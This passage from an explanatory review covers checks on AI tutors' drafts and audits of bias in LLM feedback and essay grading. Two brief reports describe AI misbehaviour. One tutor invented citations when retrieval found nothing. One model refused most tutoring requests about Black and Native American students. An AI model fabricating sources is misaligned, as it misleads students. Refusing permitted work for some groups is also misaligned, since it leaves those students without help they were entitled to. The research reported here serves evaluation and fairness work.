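Voting can lower accuracy on harder tasks. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that it did so for small models on most problems in a set of very hard science questions. When Mazdarani and Toxtli tried a vote of seven responses on their unusual algebra solutions, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy in deciding whether a solution was valid fell from 54% to 31%, and Phi-4-Reasoning's fell from 63% to 38%.

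Voting also needs short answers that a program can compare. Ten samples can all give the answer 3x + 6, but their hints won't all be identical, and matching answers don't show that a hint correctly describes what the student did.

### A second model as judge

A second language model, acting as a judge, can read the whole draft, including the explanation, so it covers more than any other automatic check. It can also look for student mistakes that the draft missed, if instructed to. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which uses a judge to train a tutor, rejects conversations in which the tutor states something false, calls a correct step wrong or a wrong step correct, or leaves a student's mistake uncorrected at the end. A judge could apply the same criteria to a draft before the student sees it.

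The verdict is more useful if it includes the type of error. The judge that Petukhova and colleagues used to evaluate tutors returns the error type and a brief reason, which a tutor could use to correct its draft.

*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge model that screens feedback on computer science assignments before students see it. The judge rates each draft on 16 qualities, including clarity and invented content, and poor ratings trigger a new draft. Prompting alone produced limited agreement with human experts on content quality. After fine-tuning on experts' scores, GPT-4.1 matched the experts in 79.8% of judgments. Those judgments cover qualities such as tone as well as accuracy, so the figure isn't the rate at which the judge catches factual errors. The student assignments were synthetic, though based on real coursework.

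The main worry is that the judge will make the same mistake as the tutor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their shared errors as correct.

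Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, which by the formula above makes them equivalent to about three and a half independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4%, but the vote didn't always select it. Colombian law is very different from school algebra, and models probably share more errors on subjects they know less well. Even so, for a school with one strong model and several weaker ones, a majority vote isn't necessarily safer than the strong model alone.

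### Trying the explanation on a simulated student

Another way to check an explanation is to see whether someone can use it. Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, did this with a weaker model in the student's place:

1. GPT-4 received the student's faulty program, a test that it failed and, if one was available, a corrected program that passed all the tests. It wrote a detailed explanation of the bug and a one-sentence hint.
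2. GPT-3.5 tried to repair the faulty program ten times with the explanation and ten times without it. The tests decided which repairs worked.
3. The hint passed if the explanation led to at least as many successful repairs as having no explanation, and either to at least five in total or to at least three more than without it.
4. If the hint failed, the system started again, up to three attempts in all. After that, it gave no hint, and a human tutor could step in.

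Two human evaluators rated the hints for 79 faulty programs from three sources. A good hint had to be correct, useful and clear without giving too much away.

| Source of the hint | Basic algorithms | Text patterns | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 66.0% good | 85.4% good | 78.3% good |
| GPT-4 with a failed test and corrected program | 82.0% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| The same, with the simulated student | 94.7% | 97.6% | 95.5% |
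| Human tutors | 92.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

The simulated student raised quality by holding back some hints. The system gave hints for only 76.0%, 87.5% and 73.3% of the programs in the three sets, while human tutors gave hints for all of them. On basic algorithms, most of the improvement came before this step, from the failed test and the corrected program.

The check was less reliable when a stronger model, GPT-4, simulated the student. Only 84.8% of the hints released for basic algorithms were good. GPT-4 could probably repair many programs even when the explanation was poor, so a successful repair was weaker evidence that the explanation had helped. Anyone repeating this method with 2026 models would need to choose a simulated student that still makes beginners' mistakes.

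An explanation can be tested on a simulated student first, but language models have difficulty imitating students. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real ones from mathematics tutoring conversations. Models that were only prompted to act as students imitated them poorly, and fine-tuned models did much better but still had clear limits. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) counts a mathematics hint as good if a simulated student then corrects the answer. An explanation that contains the full solution could easily pass such a test. The method is better at rejecting unusable explanations than at predicting what a confused 13-year-old will understand.

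### What a verifier lets through

A verifier's value depends on how often the tutor is wrong in the first place. Suppose that 5% of drafts are wrong, and that the verifier catches 80% of those but also blocks 10% of the good drafts. For 1,000 drafts, the result is:

| | Released | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Wrong drafts | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| All drafts | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

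The share of released replies that are wrong falls from 5% to about 1.2%, but 95 of the 135 blocked drafts, about 70%, are correct. As the tutor improves, a larger share of the verifier's alarms will be false unless the verifier improves too.

The base rate of errors also varies within one tutor. Herklotz and colleagues found 167 faulty pieces of StudyLabs feedback, 137 of them on students' wrong answers. By their figures, about 11% of the feedback on wrong answers contained an error, compared with 2.6% of the feedback on correct ones. With the verifier above, about half of the blocked drafts would be false alarms when the student is wrong, and more than 80% when the student is right. If an answer key already shows that the student is right, it may be better to send brief praise and skip the verifier.

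The calculation also assumes that all errors in a draft are equally easy to catch. A judge that tends to make the same conceptual errors as the tutor may catch nearly every arithmetic error but miss the same wrong explanation every time.

### Fallbacks, delay and cost

When a check blocks a draft, the system usually redrafts first so that the student still gets a reply. If redrafts were as good as first drafts and failed independently, one retry would cut the share of students without a checked reply from 13.5% to 1.8%, and the error rate among released replies would stay at about 1.2%. In practice, a question that produced one bad draft is more likely to produce another. If redrafting fails too, the system can send a prepared hint, a page of the notes or a message to a human tutor.

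Running tests and checking equations take little enough time and compute to do on every turn. Having a second model judge the draft adds the time that model takes to read and respond, and a redraft adds at least as much again. Ten samples for a vote can run in parallel, so they take little longer than one, but they use about ten times as much compute. The simulated-student check used up to 31 model outputs for each attempt. Slow or compute-heavy checks therefore suit hints that a school prepares in advance, when nobody is waiting and many students will use the result.

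Pisan's tutor limits the cost by using a judge only on risky turns, such as those involving code when the student shouldn't receive any. First, an ordinary program decides how much help the student may have, without reading the student's message. A second program removes solution code from the draft, and then the judge allows the draft, blocks it or asks for a revision. The tutor revises once, and if the new draft still contains forbidden code, the student gets a prewritten hint instead. Pisan counts blocking honest requests as a failure, because frustrated students may turn to an ordinary chatbot.

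The published tests checked whether the tutor withheld answers, not whether its statements were true. They used about two dozen scripted messages per run and no real students. In the first run, the judge flagged 43% of replies to honest requests for help for revision, and after several changes it flagged none. Some early problems did involve accuracy. The instructions required the tutor to support every statement about the course with retrieved material, and when the search found nothing relevant, the tutor invented citations. Pisan changed the instructions so that the tutor could cite only sources retrieved for that turn.

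A separate model that reviewed the replies afterwards raised false alarms for a different reason. It hadn't received the retrieved sources, so it flagged genuine citations as unsupported. A reviewing model needs the same material as the tutor to check citations.

Pisan withholds the student's message from the live judge so that a student can't write instructions that influence the verdict. This is sensible protection for a tutor that has to withhold answers, but it also means the judge can't notice when the tutor says "You wrote 3x + 5" to a student who wrote 3x + 2. A separate program could check for this by searching the student's work for any expression that the tutor's draft quotes.

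## Does feedback change with who the student appears to be, and what reduces the difference?

Verifiers check one draft at a time, so finding unequal treatment takes a counterfactual audit.

### How a counterfactual audit works

Suppose a school wants to know whether its tutor treats the bracket mistake differently when the student is learning English.

1. **Fix the work.** The auditor collects pieces of student work and keeps the task, model, settings and system prompt the same throughout.
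2. **Vary the identity.** The auditor writes versions of the prompt that differ only in a cue to who the student is. The cue may be a statement, such as "The student is an English language learner", or a hint, such as a first name. One version has no cue.
3. **Generate many replies.** Replies vary by chance, so a single pair proves nothing. The auditor runs each version many times or uses hundreds of pieces of work.
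4. **Measure the replies.** A program scores each one on something comparable, such as its reading level or how often it contains words of praise.
5. **Test against chance.** In a permutation test, a program shuffles the identity labels among the replies thousands of times and recalculates the difference each time. If only 5 of 5,000 shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

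Since only the cue changed, a difference that passes this test was caused by the cue, at least for that model and prompt. It may still be too small to matter, because with thousands of replies even a trivial difference can pass. The test also can't distinguish useful adaptation from a stereotype. Shorter sentences might be what an English learner needs, or they might be needlessly simple for a student who already reads English well.

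### Six hundred essays and twelve descriptions

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, ran an audit of this kind on comments about 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like landform on Mars is natural. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) acted as a middle-school English teacher and commented on passages to help the student revise. Each model commented on every essay once with no description of the student and once with each of 12 one-sentence descriptions, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino."

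The researchers then looked for words that were significantly more common under one description than under another. They compared feedback for each racial or ethnic minority with feedback for White students, girls with boys, and low-achieving or unmotivated students with their opposites. They compared feedback for English learners and students with learning disabilities with feedback written without a student description. For each description, they kept the 20 most distinctive words that appeared in the results for more than one model. They then calculated what share of the feedback those words made up, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topic.

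| Description of the student | Some words that became more common | Some words that became less common | Share of the 20 words, without and with the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-achieving | unclear, error, should | compelling, nuanced, consider | 10.6%, 13.0% |
| English language learner | spelling, verb, vocabulary | evidence, argument, reasoning | 4.9%, 8.7% |
| Learning disability | great, easier, let's | analysis, reasoning, vague | 3.3%, 6.6% |
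| Black | powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear | 1.0%, 2.9% |
| Hispanic | family, cultural, English | evidence, claim, counterargument | 1.7%, 3.7% |
| Asian | respect, academic, polished | evidence, claim, confusing | 2.4%, 3.9% |
| Female | love, empathy, feel | data, claim, detail | 6.1%, 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, love | nuanced, academic, structure | 5.8%, 10.1% |

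Some of the comments are easier to judge than the word counts. When a supposed English learner wrote a lower-case "i", GPT-4o explained that capitalising it was "an important rule in English grammar". When the student was supposedly Asian, it recommended the capital "to show self-respect and attention to detail". GPT-3.5-turbo suggested that a girl write about how community service could benefit "girls like us". Supposedly White students were more often advised to avoid the first person and find better evidence.

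Tan and colleagues found that Black, Hispanic, Asian and female students, and those with a learning disability or low motivation, received more praise and less constructive criticism than their counterparts. Earlier research had found the same two patterns, too much praise and too little criticism, in human teachers. The harm is less obvious than that of an insult. A student whose argument lacks evidence may be pleased to read that it is powerful, but won't learn that it needs evidence.

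Some increase in the percentages was almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose the 20 words for being distinctive in this feedback and then counted them in the same feedback. The word lists for race and gender also depended on the essay topic. Only 24% to 38% of their top words were the same for both essay questions, compared with 63% to 72% for achievement, learning needs and motivation. No student read the comments, so the study can't show whether they led anyone to revise an essay less well. It does show that a one-sentence label changed what all four models commented on.

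### Feedback for boys and girls

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, measured differences in meaning instead of counting words. They converted each piece of feedback into an embedding, the kind of number list that retrieval uses, and calculated the distance between two pieces as

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction, which usually means that the texts say much the same thing. A permutation test with 5,000 shuffles then checked whether changing the gender cue moved the feedback further than chance would.

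In one experiment, the prompt described the student as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school. Across 600 essays, the feedback for John and Emily differed significantly in three of the six models. The difference was 0.20 standard deviations for GPT-5 mini, 0.62 for GPT-4o mini and 1.19 for Llama 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller Qwen version of DeepSeek-R1 showed no detectable difference. The type of school changed along with the name and pronouns, so gender alone may not explain the effect.

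The other experiment kept the prompt the same and swapped gendered words in the essays, such as "he" for "she". Replacing male words with female ones shifted the feedback in all six models, with effects of 0.26 to 0.29 standard deviations. The opposite swap had no clear effect in any model. Du and colleagues read this as a persistent hidden bias, but the swapped words often described people in the essay rather than its author. In one essay, for example, a friend who wants to be a "Seagoing Cowboy" became one who wants to be a Cowgirl. The two swaps also used different essays, which may explain some of the asymmetry. The shift was also small. For GPT-5 mini, it added about 0.009 to the distance, while feedback on unchanged essays already differed by about 0.16 between runs.

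The researchers also looked at whether feedback supported students' autonomy ("You could have used...") or directed them ("Avoid overly complex sentences"). Autonomy-supporting expressions occurred 28.0 times per 100 words for boys, 27.1 for girls and 25.5 for the student of unstated gender. These counts give little support to the contrast in the researchers' examples from GPT-4o mini, where the boy gets more suggestions and the girl more orders. Even the small gap between boys and girls may be an overestimate, because the samples came from feedback that already differed noticeably between groups. Llama 3 8B showed a clearer difference, using "you" and similar words 8.5 times per 100 words before the swap to female words and 15.8 times after it.

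### Easier explanations for poorer students

A student's identity can also affect what a tutor teaches. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on two tasks, choosing a student's explanation from several at different levels of difficulty and writing a new one. The prompt gave one characteristic of the student, such as "low-income". The explanations differed most by income and disability, and least by race and sex.

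The direction of the difference was not consistent. GPT-4o chose harder news articles for disabled students than for able-bodied ones, but wrote simpler explanations for them. To explain exchange rates, it told a low-income student about trading apples for oranges, and assumed that a high-income student might be involved in international business. The article choices show that a tutor that retrieves approved material can still treat students unequally if a model decides who gets which page.

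*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with fuller profiles of Indian and American students and four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B. It measured the reading level of explanations in US school grades, using formulas based on word and sentence length. On Indian engineering entrance problems, GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged grade 11.2 for high-income Americans and 10.6 for low-income ones. Explanations were at grade 10.6 for disabled Americans and 11.3 for other Americans, though GPT-OSS-20B sometimes gave disabled students the more complex text. Most differences by caste, race and gender were not significant. However, disadvantages added up, and the gap between the most and least privileged profiles reached 2.55 grades.

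Their most extreme example is a problem about a lamp and a capacitor connected to an alternating current. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote at a grade 18.7 reading level for a wealthy city student at one of India's elite engineering institutes, and at grade 8.4 for a disabled, low-income rural student at a state college. The second student was at a real disadvantage, because the explanation spent so long on basic definitions that it reached its length limit before the answer. But both explanations got the voltage across the capacitor wrong. They subtracted 100 from 200 to get 100 volts, which doesn't work for alternating current, and the correct value is about 173 volts. A higher reading level is therefore poor evidence of better teaching, and the researchers make no claim about which level is best.

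### Eid egg hunts and other languages

Teachers can ask a model to adapt word problems to students' culture so that the problems feel familiar. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) had Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro adapt 60 English word problems for students in India, Pakistan and Italy, in seven languages. The models used prices in taka, the currency of Bangladesh, in some problems for Bengali speakers in India, and turned some Easter egg hunts into Eid activities.

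The three models made the same substitution for a name, food or other detail in only 33.5% of cases, so the "local" details a student sees depend heavily on the choice of model. The adapted problems also had less variety than the originals in every combination of language and model. Some of that loss may come from the measurement, because the researchers translated the details back into English with Google Translate before comparing them, which can merge different words. A teacher reading one problem would notice the egg hunt but not the repetition of the same few names and foods across problems.

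Language can affect the quality of help even without any cultural content. *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on identifying mathematical misconceptions, choosing feedback and tutoring a simulated student. Average scores were 70.9% in English, 67.8% in Ukrainian, 63.1% in Hindi and 49.7% in Telugu. The tasks were machine-translated from English, so poor translation may account for part of the gap. The low Telugu average was mainly due to two weaker models. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* reports that English hints can help simulated students, but that the best language for hints varies with both the student's language and the model.

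### A test of behaviour plans

Teachers also use models to write about students. In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit that reviews technology for children, published a risk assessment of four AI assistants for teachers. Its researchers asked two of them, MagicSchool and Google's Gemini, for plans to help a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They made the same request 50 times with names typical of white students and 50 times with names typical of Black students (Chalkbeat, *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*, 2025).

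Behaviour plans for students with Black-sounding names were more punitive overall. Gemini's plan for Annie emphasised "consistent non-escalating responses", while its plan for Lakeesha called for "immediate" responses to aggression. Google switched off the shortcut that offered such plans while it ran more tests. Both companies said they couldn't reproduce the result. Neither Common Sense Media's announcement nor Chalkbeat's account gives the size of the difference or a significance test, so the dispute is hard to settle. Whatever the name test shows, Common Sense Media advises against using AI for behaviour plans at all, because they need information gathered about a student over a long time, which the assistant doesn't have.

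### What reduces the difference

Leaving out the student's identity is the best-supported remedy. In Tan and colleagues' audit, stated descriptions often influenced the feedback about ten times as much as the real characteristics of the students who wrote the essays, so removing the descriptions should remove most of the effect. Names such as Lakisha and Juan, used in place of descriptions, had smaller and less consistent effects. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that models can infer some traits from writing alone, so leaving out identity can't remove all of the effect. MagicSchool already tells teachers not to enter names, but a tutor connected to a school's records may receive them automatically.

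Telling the model to ignore identity is easier but less dependable. The audits above didn't test such an instruction. The nearest evidence comes from Weissburg and colleagues. In their tests, models' responses sometimes included an objection to choosing an explanation by a student's background, but still chose one. Those choices did not noticeably change the overall bias. Outright refusals created another inequality, with Llama 3.1 405B refusing more than 90% of requests about Black and Native American students and fewer than 20% of those about any other group.

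A fixed rubric could help when a model leaves out criticism. If every set of comments must cover the claim, the evidence, the reasoning and the language, a model can't give an English learner feedback only on spelling. The rubric would do less about tone, since a phrase like "girls like us" could appear under any of the four headings. These studies didn't test this remedy directly either.

Developers can run a counterfactual audit before release and change the prompt or model if the differences look harmful. The audit should test the finished product with its own instructions, because published audits mostly tested general models that are old by the standards of late 2026. When Tan and colleagues repeated their analysis with fewer essays, they needed about 300 to get reasonably stable word lists. A teacher with 30 essays would find only the most obvious differences, so the company or a large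 school district should run the audit.

Teacher review works for problems that are visible in a single text. *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* (Aniefuna, November 2026) reports a study in which seven mathematics teachers used ChatGPT to adapt problems to their students' interests. They had to correct suggestions such as using Minecraft, a game made of square blocks, to teach circles. Reviewers can miss even visible errors, and *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026) cites research in which teachers struggled to find mistakes in generated problems. Unequal treatment is even harder to spot. In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney, who directs AI programs at Common Sense Media, said the individual plans for Black-sounding names had looked "pretty good". He saw the pattern only when he compared the two whole sets.

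### Hiding identity or adapting to it

Withholding all information about a student can make a tutor's hints less useful. A newcomer to English may not understand an idiom in a hint, and a student with a reading disability may need the hint in short steps. A tutor without this information will write for a typical student, which is also a choice about whom to serve. Tan and colleagues argue that responding to students' characteristics may be better than "blindness" to them, provided developers say openly how the tutor should respond. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* likewise recommends giving these tools information about learning needs.

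The counterargument is that labels are a poor guide to individual students. Some students with a learning disability read slowly but reason well, yet the models responded to that label with simpler words and less analysis. An English learner may have written the best argument in the class. Torney also points out that struggling readers need some text at their own grade level, and won't catch up if they get only simplified versions all year.

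Much of this conflict goes away if the prompt states the student's need and leaves out the label. A teacher could write, "Use short sentences and explain idioms, but comment on the argument as fully as for anyone else." This gives the newcomer accessible language without a label that could lead the model to assume other weaknesses. Writing such a prompt takes more work than ticking a box in a student record, and the writer has to know the student well. Gupta, Patil and colleagues suggest offering explanations at several levels and letting students choose. That suits students who know what they need, but a student who lacks confidence may keep choosing the easiest version.

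## Are machine-given marks accurate, and are they fair to every group?

Bias is easier to measure in marks than in comments because marks are already numbers. If people have marked the same work, a school can calculate how far a language-model grader's marks differ from theirs, and whether the difference is larger for some students than for others.

### From an essay to a mark

A grader's prompt usually contains the question, the student's answer and a rubric, which lists what earns each mark. *Calibration of AI large language models with human subject matter experts* describes a typical example from dental education, in which ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek-3 marked 2,358 short answers, giving 0 to 3 points each for clarity, accuracy, completeness, and grammar and language. The researchers extracted the scores from the models' replies, and two experts settled any that were ambiguous.

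Many prompts also include a few marked examples to show the model how strict to be. Another approach is to fine-tune the model on human-marked work. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B trained on 480 marked essays to reply with only a number, such as 3.5. A number alone is easy to record, but it gives a student no explanation to dispute. Other graders add a comment, ideally before the mark.

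### How close is a grader to a human marker?

Gayed ran this grader on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for people who want to study in English. Trained raters had marked the essays in 2006 and 2007, and the public collection sorts them into three bands. Gayed converted the grader's marks into the same bands.

| Human raters' band | Grader: low | Grader: medium | Grader: high |
|---|---|---|---|
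| Low | 766 | 562 | 2 |
| Medium | 268 | 5,579 | 721 |
| High | 0 | 1,134 | 3,068 |

The grader chose the same band as the raters for 77.8% of the essays. That sounds good, but a grader that called every essay medium would have been right 54.3% of the time. Exact agreement also treats a near miss like a bad one. Researchers therefore usually report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which compares the disagreements with those that chance would produce and counts large ones more heavily:

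QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ × Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ × Eᵢⱼ)

- Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that people put in band i and the grader put in band j.
- Eᵢⱼ is the number expected there if the grader's marks were dealt out at random among the essays. It equals the total for row i times the total for column j, divided by the number of essays.
- wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² is the penalty, which is 0 for the same band, 1 for the next band and 4 for two bands apart.

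In the table, the marks differ by one band for 2,685 essays and by two bands for 2 essays, so the penalties add up to 2,693. Assigning the marks at random would give about 9,048. The QWK is therefore 1 − 2,693/9,048, or 0.70, on a scale where a perfect grader scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies from before September 2025. Most values for agreement between models and human raters fell between 0.3 and 0.8. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are good. The reviewers did not calculate an average because some studies reported only their best result and others reported dozens. Agreement tended to be higher with newer models, detailed rubrics and marked examples, and lower on ordinary classroom essays than on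 standard research collections. Only three studies covered primary-school children.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) found that the prompt affected how closely models matched human marks on 541 essays by American third- and fourth-graders. With a rubric and an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4o's QWK was 0.46 and Claude Sonnet 4's was 0.30. These rose to 0.72 and 0.69 when the prompt also described the children's level and included five marked essays. PEG, a conventional scoring program trained on earlier essays, reached 0.76, and two human raters reached 0.91 on the small sample that both had marked. On a scale from 6 to 30, the two raters gave exactly the same total only 28% of the time, and GPT-4o with its best prompt matched the main rater's total 20% of the time.

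QWK can mislead when used to compare fairness between groups, because it depends on how widely the marks are spread. Gayed's grader put 76.5% of German speakers' essays and 76.1% of Arabic speakers' essays in the right band, but its QWK was 0.53 for German speakers and 0.69 for Arabic speakers. Hardly any German speakers had written low-band essays, so chance alone would have produced fairly small disagreements. A lower QWK for one group therefore doesn't show that the grader was less fair to that group. It also doesn't show whether the marks were too high or too low.

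### The score gap

The *score gap* does show direction. For each group, subtract the human mark from the machine mark on every piece of work and take the average. The gap is the difference between the two averages. Suppose that a school has these results on a six-point scale:

| | Native speakers | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Average human mark | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Average machine mark | 3.9 | 3.2 |
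| Machine minus human | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The score gap is −0.4 − (−0.1) = −0.3. The machine marks differ by 0.7 points between the groups, but the human marks already differ by 0.4. If the other students had been the stronger writers, with a human average of 4.5 and a machine average of 4.1, the score gap would still be −0.3.

A raw difference in scores between groups does not by itself show unfair marking, because it may also reflect unequal schooling. *Content vs. Form* (2026) reports a raw difference of 0.67 points out of 6 between the essay scores of American students from families of different socioeconomic status. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* reports that ChatGPT gave Black students lower scores than Asian students, but describes its demographic bias as minimal.

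The score gap uses human marks as the standard, which may also be biased. If human markers took off 0.3 points for unfamiliar phrasing and the grader did the same, the score gap would be zero even though both sets of marks were unfair. A grader trained on such marks would learn to make the same deduction.

### GPT-4o and Asian American students

Johnson and Zhang (2024), researchers at ETS, which runs the TOEFL, reported the best-known score gap in *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*. They tested GPT-4o without giving it any marked examples. The Hechinger Report published figures from a June 2024 draft, which covered 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. Expert raters had marked the essays from 1 to 6, and GPT-4o used the same scoring guide. Neither the raters nor GPT-4o was told the students' race.

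GPT-4o gave every group lower scores than people did, averaging 2.8 overall compared with 3.7. Asian American students averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from people, a difference of 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students. Johnson and Zhang considered this extra gap of about 0.2 points large enough to matter but could not explain it.

The gap could come from harshness towards strong writing rather than a response to ethnicity. A grader that gave every essay three quarters of its human mark would turn averages of 3.7 and 4.3 into 2.8 and 3.2, which are GPT-4o's averages. GPT-4o did give few high marks, awarding three 6s where people had awarded 732. Asian American students had the highest average in this collection, so this kind of marking would take the most from them. That would still be unfair to them, but it would be easier to correct than a response to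 ethnicity.

Other graders have shown different patterns. An older ETS program, e-rater, marked TOEFL essays from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher than people did, possibly because it rewarded well-structured paragraphs that students had memorised. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide* (2025) gave eight newer models some marked examples and found that seven had similar errors for Asian and non-Asian writers on most types of essay. On commentaries and suggestions, several models' error rates differed by up to 5% between racial or age groups. The ETS result is therefore a good reason to test a grader, though it doesn't reliably predict what the test will find.

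### Can a grader tell who wrote an essay?

*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* tested GPT-4o in April 2025 on 5,592 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, and marked the essay from 1 to 6. It could answer "uncertain" for either guess. The paper found that writing alone can reveal some of a student's traits.

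GPT-4o usually declined to guess the writer's gender. On average, it guessed for 8% of the essays on each topic and was right about 92% of those. It nearly always guessed the writer's language background and was right 82% of the time, but about 90% of the students were native speakers, so answering "native" every time would have been right more often. GPT-4o beat that strategy on only one of the six topics, distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. On that topic it was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for always answering "native".

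The researchers then compared the marks with human ones. When GPT-4o had guessed a writer's language background correctly, its errors were on average 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. When it had guessed wrongly or was uncertain, its errors were 0.04 points smaller for non-native writers. Gender made little difference.

GPT-4o marked the essays in a separate session, without being asked about language, so the result doesn't mean that it identified non-native students and then marked them differently. The non-native writers it recognised probably had the most noticeable features of non-native English, and those features could have affected the mark directly. The researchers also don't report whether the larger errors raised or lowered marks, so the result isn't a score gap. Two thirds of the 561 non-native writers wrote about distance learning, leaving between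 26 and 60 for each other topic.

### Eleven first languages

Gayed's TOEFL collection is much better balanced, with 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages. None of its eight essay questions appeared in the grader's training, and the grader was about equally accurate on all of them. Within each band assigned by human raters, however, the grader gave different average marks to speakers of different languages.

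| First language | Essays that human raters put in the high band | Grader's marks compared with the average for the band (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28.5% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23.0% | −0.34 |
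| Arabic | 18.1% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 |

Within the same band, speakers of the four European languages received between 0.21 and 0.33 points more than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean, on a five-point scale. This gap changed the band that some essays received. Of the essays that people had put in the high band, the grader also put 85.6% of those by German speakers there, but only 51.6% of those by Japanese speakers. It put the rest in the medium band.

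The mix of languages in the training essays doesn't explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote nearly equal numbers of them (56 and 52), but the grader's marks were low for one group and high for the other. Chinese speakers wrote the most (83) and still received marks below the average for their band.

Gayed could not determine whether the pattern was bias, because the bands are too broad. The "high" band covers human marks from 4.0 to 5.0. If German speakers in that band mostly wrote essays worth 5.0 and Japanese speakers mostly wrote essays worth 4.0, a fair grader would also give the two groups different marks.

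The table offers some support for this innocent explanation, because its two columns put the languages in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. A group with many essays in the high band probably also has more essays near the top of each band. But the same order could appear if certain features of non-native English lowered the human and machine marks alike. The raters' original marks, or a second human marking of some of the essays, would help to settle the question. Until one of these is examined, the differences are not a measured score gap.

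### The same answer in different English

A counterfactual audit avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same work. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers, such as "2x is becoming 8". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked the originals and the 180 rewrites from 1 to 10. The prompt instructed them not to penalise grammar, spelling, style, informal language or non-standard English.

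The essays lost marks anyway:

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |

All six differences were statistically significant. Of the 12 comparisons in mathematics and programming, only one was significant, with Qwen deducting 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. With 12 comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.

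The contrast between subjects makes sense, because a model can check that x = 4 however the answer is worded, while an essay's argument is harder to separate from its wording. That difficulty also weakens the experiment, because rewriting a formal essay in slang may make its argument less precise, and the researchers did not have people re-mark the rewritten versions to check. The mathematics result may be too reassuring, since the models gave nearly full marks to most of the answers. Phrasing might matter more for half-correct answers, which leave more room for judgment.

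Jadhav and colleagues found that an instruction against bias wasn't enough to remove the penalty. They conclude that such instructions fail, but they didn't run the same test without one, so the instruction may have reduced the penalty. A school can easily check this on its own grader, which is probably newer, by having it mark the same pairs of answers with and without the instruction.

### Separating language from content

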